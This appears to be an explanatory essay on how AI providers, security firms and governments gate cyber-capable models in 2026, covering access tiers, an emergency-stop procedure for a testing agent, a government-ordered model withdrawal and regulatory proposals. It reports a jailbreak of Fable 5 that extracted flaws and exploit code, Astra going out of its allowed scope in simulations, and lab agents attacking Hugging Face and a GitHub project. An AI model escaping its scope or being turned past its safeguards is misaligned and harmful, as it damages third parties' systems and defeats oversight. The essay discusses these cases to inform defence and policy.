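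Providers move customers to higher tiers mainly on the basis of their credentials. An organisation with Defense Access can apply to Anthropic for a higher tier, and it keeps its existing access during the review. An applicant that fails can try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The higher tier doesn't require a record of how the applicant has used the lower one.

### When to take freedom away

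A single event can justify tightening a permission, although loosening one may take hundreds of test runs. The firm should restrict first and investigate afterwards, because an unnecessary restriction usually wastes a few hours of work, whereas an agent that keeps a permission it has already abused could harm patients.

| Event | Immediate change | What restores the permission |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to leave its scope | The emergency stop | A known cause, a repair and a clean run of the scope tests |
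| A credential leaks or a tester leaves | The firm cancels that person's or agent's logins | New credentials and a check of the log for misuse |
| A sandbox test fails | The agent doesn't start | A repair and a full repeat of the tests |
| The target changes owner or address | All work on that target stops | A new signature from the right owner |
| The firm adopts a new model | Every action that changes a target needs approval | The firm's refusal, scope and sandbox tests, run on the new model |

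A provider can restrict access just as abruptly. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The firm therefore needs another way to finish urgent work, such as a tester who can do it by hand.

### Expiry, renewal and new models

The clinic's written scope ends at 18:00 on 18 December, and from then on the gateway refuses every call. If the work isn't finished, the clinic's head of IT has to sign again after checking the targets, the owners and the emergency contact. Automatic renewal would skip that check and keep permissions active after everyone had forgotten why they existed.

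Anthropic's programme rules set no end date for an approval, but the conditions for keeping it get stricter over time. From 15 December, Defense Access will require a sign-in method that a fake login page can't capture. OpenAI's hardware-key rule is similar. A member who ignores such a deadline loses the permission without anyone reviewing the account.

New models make permissions harder to manage, because an approval granted for one model may carry over to a much more capable one. Anthropic's three tiers include new models as they come out, so customers don't have to reapply every few weeks. However, a team approved in October may gain access in January to capabilities that nobody had assessed when it applied. OpenAI avoids this by setting access separately for each model, but users get more refusals from its newest models as a result.

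When Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into the new programme, existing members moved into the highest tier. They kept access to the models they already used, under the old terms and without reapproval. Reviewing them all again could have interrupted repairs to critical software. However, two organisations in the same tier may be working under different security requirements until the old terms lapse. The exemption covers "current models", so Anthropic can still require a review for later ones.

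### What the providers changed in 2026

Evidence about a model can lead its developer to restrict everyone's access at once, as when OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and added monitors that can interrupt high-risk activity.

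On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in a post. Astra had solved every task on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Some of those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, based partly on the jailbreak and honeypot results. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported the release on 4 September, about a month after the pause.

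The capability results justified tighter limits, and the safeguard results justified loosening them again. The decision to loosen them is easier to dispute, because OpenAI was judging its own product and Astra had gone out of scope in AISI's simulations when its instructions left internet use unclear. OpenAI did open the model in stages. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers could use its full abilities at first. OpenAI planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue, but at the end of November customers with Blue alone had only the standard safeguards.

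In August OpenAI made hardware keys compulsory for individual members. It also changed the app's default settings and interface to encourage customers to leave Codex's full-access mode for one with automated review, but it didn't require them to switch. Defaults change what most people do, but the customers who most want an unrestricted agent can switch back. An operator that wants all actions reviewed has to enforce the setting itself.

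Anthropic's main change to Project Glasswing was to expand it from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among the new organisations.

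Anthropic also reversed a rule about what members could reveal. At first, members had to keep the flaws they found confidential, which Anthropic says participants requested. In May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, objected in a letter, and Quartz (2026) quotes him as saying that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, members may now tell other companies, governments, software maintainers, journalists and the public, provided they follow responsible disclosure practices. Organisations outside the programme can therefore learn about flaws they need to repair.

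### When a government withdrew two models

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

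The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

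Anthropic's account comes from the party that lost its product for over two weeks, but it exposes a real gap, since no agreed standard existed for when a jailbreak is serious enough to withdraw a model. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can already do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
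- How easily can others find it?

The Amazon technique would score low on the first. A common scale would not settle who does the scoring, and a provider has a reason to score jailbreaks of its own models low.

Operators should also plan for losing access to the model in the middle of a job. If the clinic's agent places a 15-minute block on a suspicious address and the provider then cuts off the model, the agent can't remove the block, so the gateway has to enforce the time limit itself.

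### The order of an emergency stop

Suppose that at 02:10 the gateway reports a connection from the clinic's staging server to the payment provider, which should have been impossible. The test lead should take four steps in order.

1. Halt the agent. The test lead pauses its virtual machine, cuts the network connections of both that machine and the staging server, and stops any scans still running. Pausing, unlike shutting down, keeps the contents of the memory as evidence.
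2. Revoke the credentials. The firm cancels every token the agent had and closes any session it had opened, since a session can outlast the token that started it. Passwords that the agent found belong to somebody else, and only their owners can change them.
3. Preserve the log. The firm copies it to separate storage, sends the latest hash to the clinic and suspends scheduled deletions. Otherwise, the stored output of record 1482 would disappear on 17 January, possibly before anyone had examined it.
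4. Notify the owners. The test lead phones the clinic's duty engineer and the payment provider with the times, the addresses and whatever the agent sent or took. The firm should also tell the model's provider, which may be able to check for similar behaviour elsewhere.

The firm should halt the agent before revoking its credentials, because an agent that loses one credential may look for another. If the halt fails, the firm should immediately revoke the credentials and block network access. If two people are available, one can phone the owners while the other copies the log. The contact numbers have to be ready beforehand.

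The provider may stop the agent before the operator does. When OpenAI's monitor pauses an Astra task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, which lets other software call the model directly, the task stops instead. An operator's software might treat this as a crash and restart the job, when it should treat it as an alarm. OpenAI warns that some of these stops will be false alarms, including in long tasks unrelated to security.

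Anyone on the team should be able to stop the agent, but a named person who has read the log must decide whether to restart it. For the clinic, the engineer should take part in that decision, because the firm has a deadline and may be too eager to resume.

### The dispute over providers as gatekeepers

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which defenders get the strongest tools, and they also sell those tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes a new centre of power in the industry and reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security company that gets access early can find flaws its competitors can't. Axios also notes that selective access lets both companies make money from risky models while they consider going public.

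Those without access may be harmed in ways the provider never sees. A person interviewed for Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* expects defenders to gain more from AI in the end but thinks attackers have the momentum now. In this person's view, security teams already know about more problems than they have the staff to fix, and AI is good at relieving that shortage. A small hospital supplier without access has the same shortage as a bank, with fewer staff to handle it.

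Another criticism applies even if the provider chooses perfectly. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that admission by a vendor doesn't make a business ready to use the model, and that it also needs its own guardrails. The incidents of 2026 strongly support this. OpenAI and AISI were entitled to use the models that attacked Hugging Face and a stranger's GitHub project, but their control over what the agents could reach failed.

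The providers reply that opening everything at once would also arm attackers. Anthropic says Glasswing gave defenders time to repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. In June, it acknowledged that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. Some selection of users was therefore hard to avoid. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

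The argument justifies restricting access, but not letting the companies that profit from the restriction decide who gets it. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might be the best place for its large-scale security work. Such a body could publish its admission criteria and hear complaints from rejected applicants.

### The case for government review, and the current proposals

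A government can bind every company, including those that would ignore a voluntary rule, and voters can hold it responsible. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked the Senate to let the government set mandatory safety standards. They also want independent audits, because companies decide how much to disclose when disclosure is voluntary.

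Anthropic accepts part of this case. While objecting to the June order, it said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It has since promised US agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Its lobbying may conflict with this position. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft bill from the company could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

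The June order also shows the risk of government control without a settled process. Officials withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a technique that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing new. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a fragile truce. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

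Congress now has three serious proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | An advanced model needs approval before release |
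| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to addressing the summer's incidents, because it covers models a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would take 18 months to start. A White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

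Hashim and colleagues describe these proposals as regulating models rather than customers. The proposals might determine whether a model like GPT-6 Cyber can be released, but the provider would still choose which testing firms may use it. Only Anthropic's highest tier currently involves the government in reviewing applicants.

The European Commission is looking at how OpenAI and Anthropic contain their agents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had asked both companies for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing their replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to the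 lab incidents, since some think its research exemption covers them, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

### Do open-weight models make access tiers pointless?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no provider can check the user, screen the requests or withdraw access. If such a model is as good at attacking systems as a restricted one, access tiers inconvenience defenders without hindering attackers.

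A benchmark from late November gives this objection some force. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests agents on 100 private practice websites and programming interfaces without giving them the source code. An agent solves one only if it proves every step of the attack chain.

| Model | Weights | Solved, of 100 | Stopped by refusals | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
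| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 22 | 0 | $41.97 |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 21 | 0 | $19.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 21 | 0 | $1.59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 12 | 0 | $14.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 12 | 1 | $16.19 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 5 | 0 | $9.01 |

A difference of one solve out of 100 is well within chance, so DeepSeek's model did about as well as the leader on this test, at roughly a twenty-sixth of the cost. Anthropic's own investigation in June found similar evidence for simpler work, when Kimi K2.7, an older relative of the Kimi model in the table, produced the exploit code that had led the government to act against Fable 5.

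However, BB Arena's ranking leaves out many restricted models, because it excludes the 11 configurations that refusals stopped in more than 10 of the 100 tasks. A refused task counts as unsolved, so their scores would understate their skill. The one refusal for GPT-5.6 Sol can have lowered its score by at most one solve. GPT-6 Sol's low score has another cause, perhaps that it spent about six minutes on each task, compared with 24 for Opus 5.

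Whether to count refusals depends on which user the comparison is about. An attacker without special access gets the model with its refusals, so a free model that solves 21 tasks may be the better tool. A verified defender gets the model with fewer refusals, but the ranking omits the restricted models Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber. Other tests suggest the restricted models are well ahead. In those tests, GPT-6 Cyber and both Astra models did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved as many tasks in this ranking as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody has published the same comparison with DeepSeek's model, so the size of their lead over it is unknown.

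The lead will also shrink. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos, possibly without safeguards, within 6 to 12 months, a period that has just begun.

A delay of months still helps defenders, because a repaired flaw stays closed after attackers get the better tool. Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and repairing them. Suppose a company learns of 1,000 flaws and repairs 100 a month. A six-month delay lets it close 600 before attackers can find them as easily. If it repairs only 20 a month, it closes 120. The value of the delay depends on how fast people repair software and install the updates, and on who gets access, since a defender outside the programme may have to wait those months for the tool.

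This suggests that a provider should restrict a skill only while its model is much better at it than freely available models, and should review the restriction whenever a strong open-weight model comes out. Blocking a defender from work that DeepSeek's model does for $1.59 protects very little. Chaining new flaws in a hardened browser, as Astra did, is still worth restricting.

The objection doesn't apply to the operator's action tiers. If the security firm replaced Claude with a downloaded model, it would lose the provider's classifiers and monitoring, but the clinic's scope, the sandbox, the approval gate and the log would still work.
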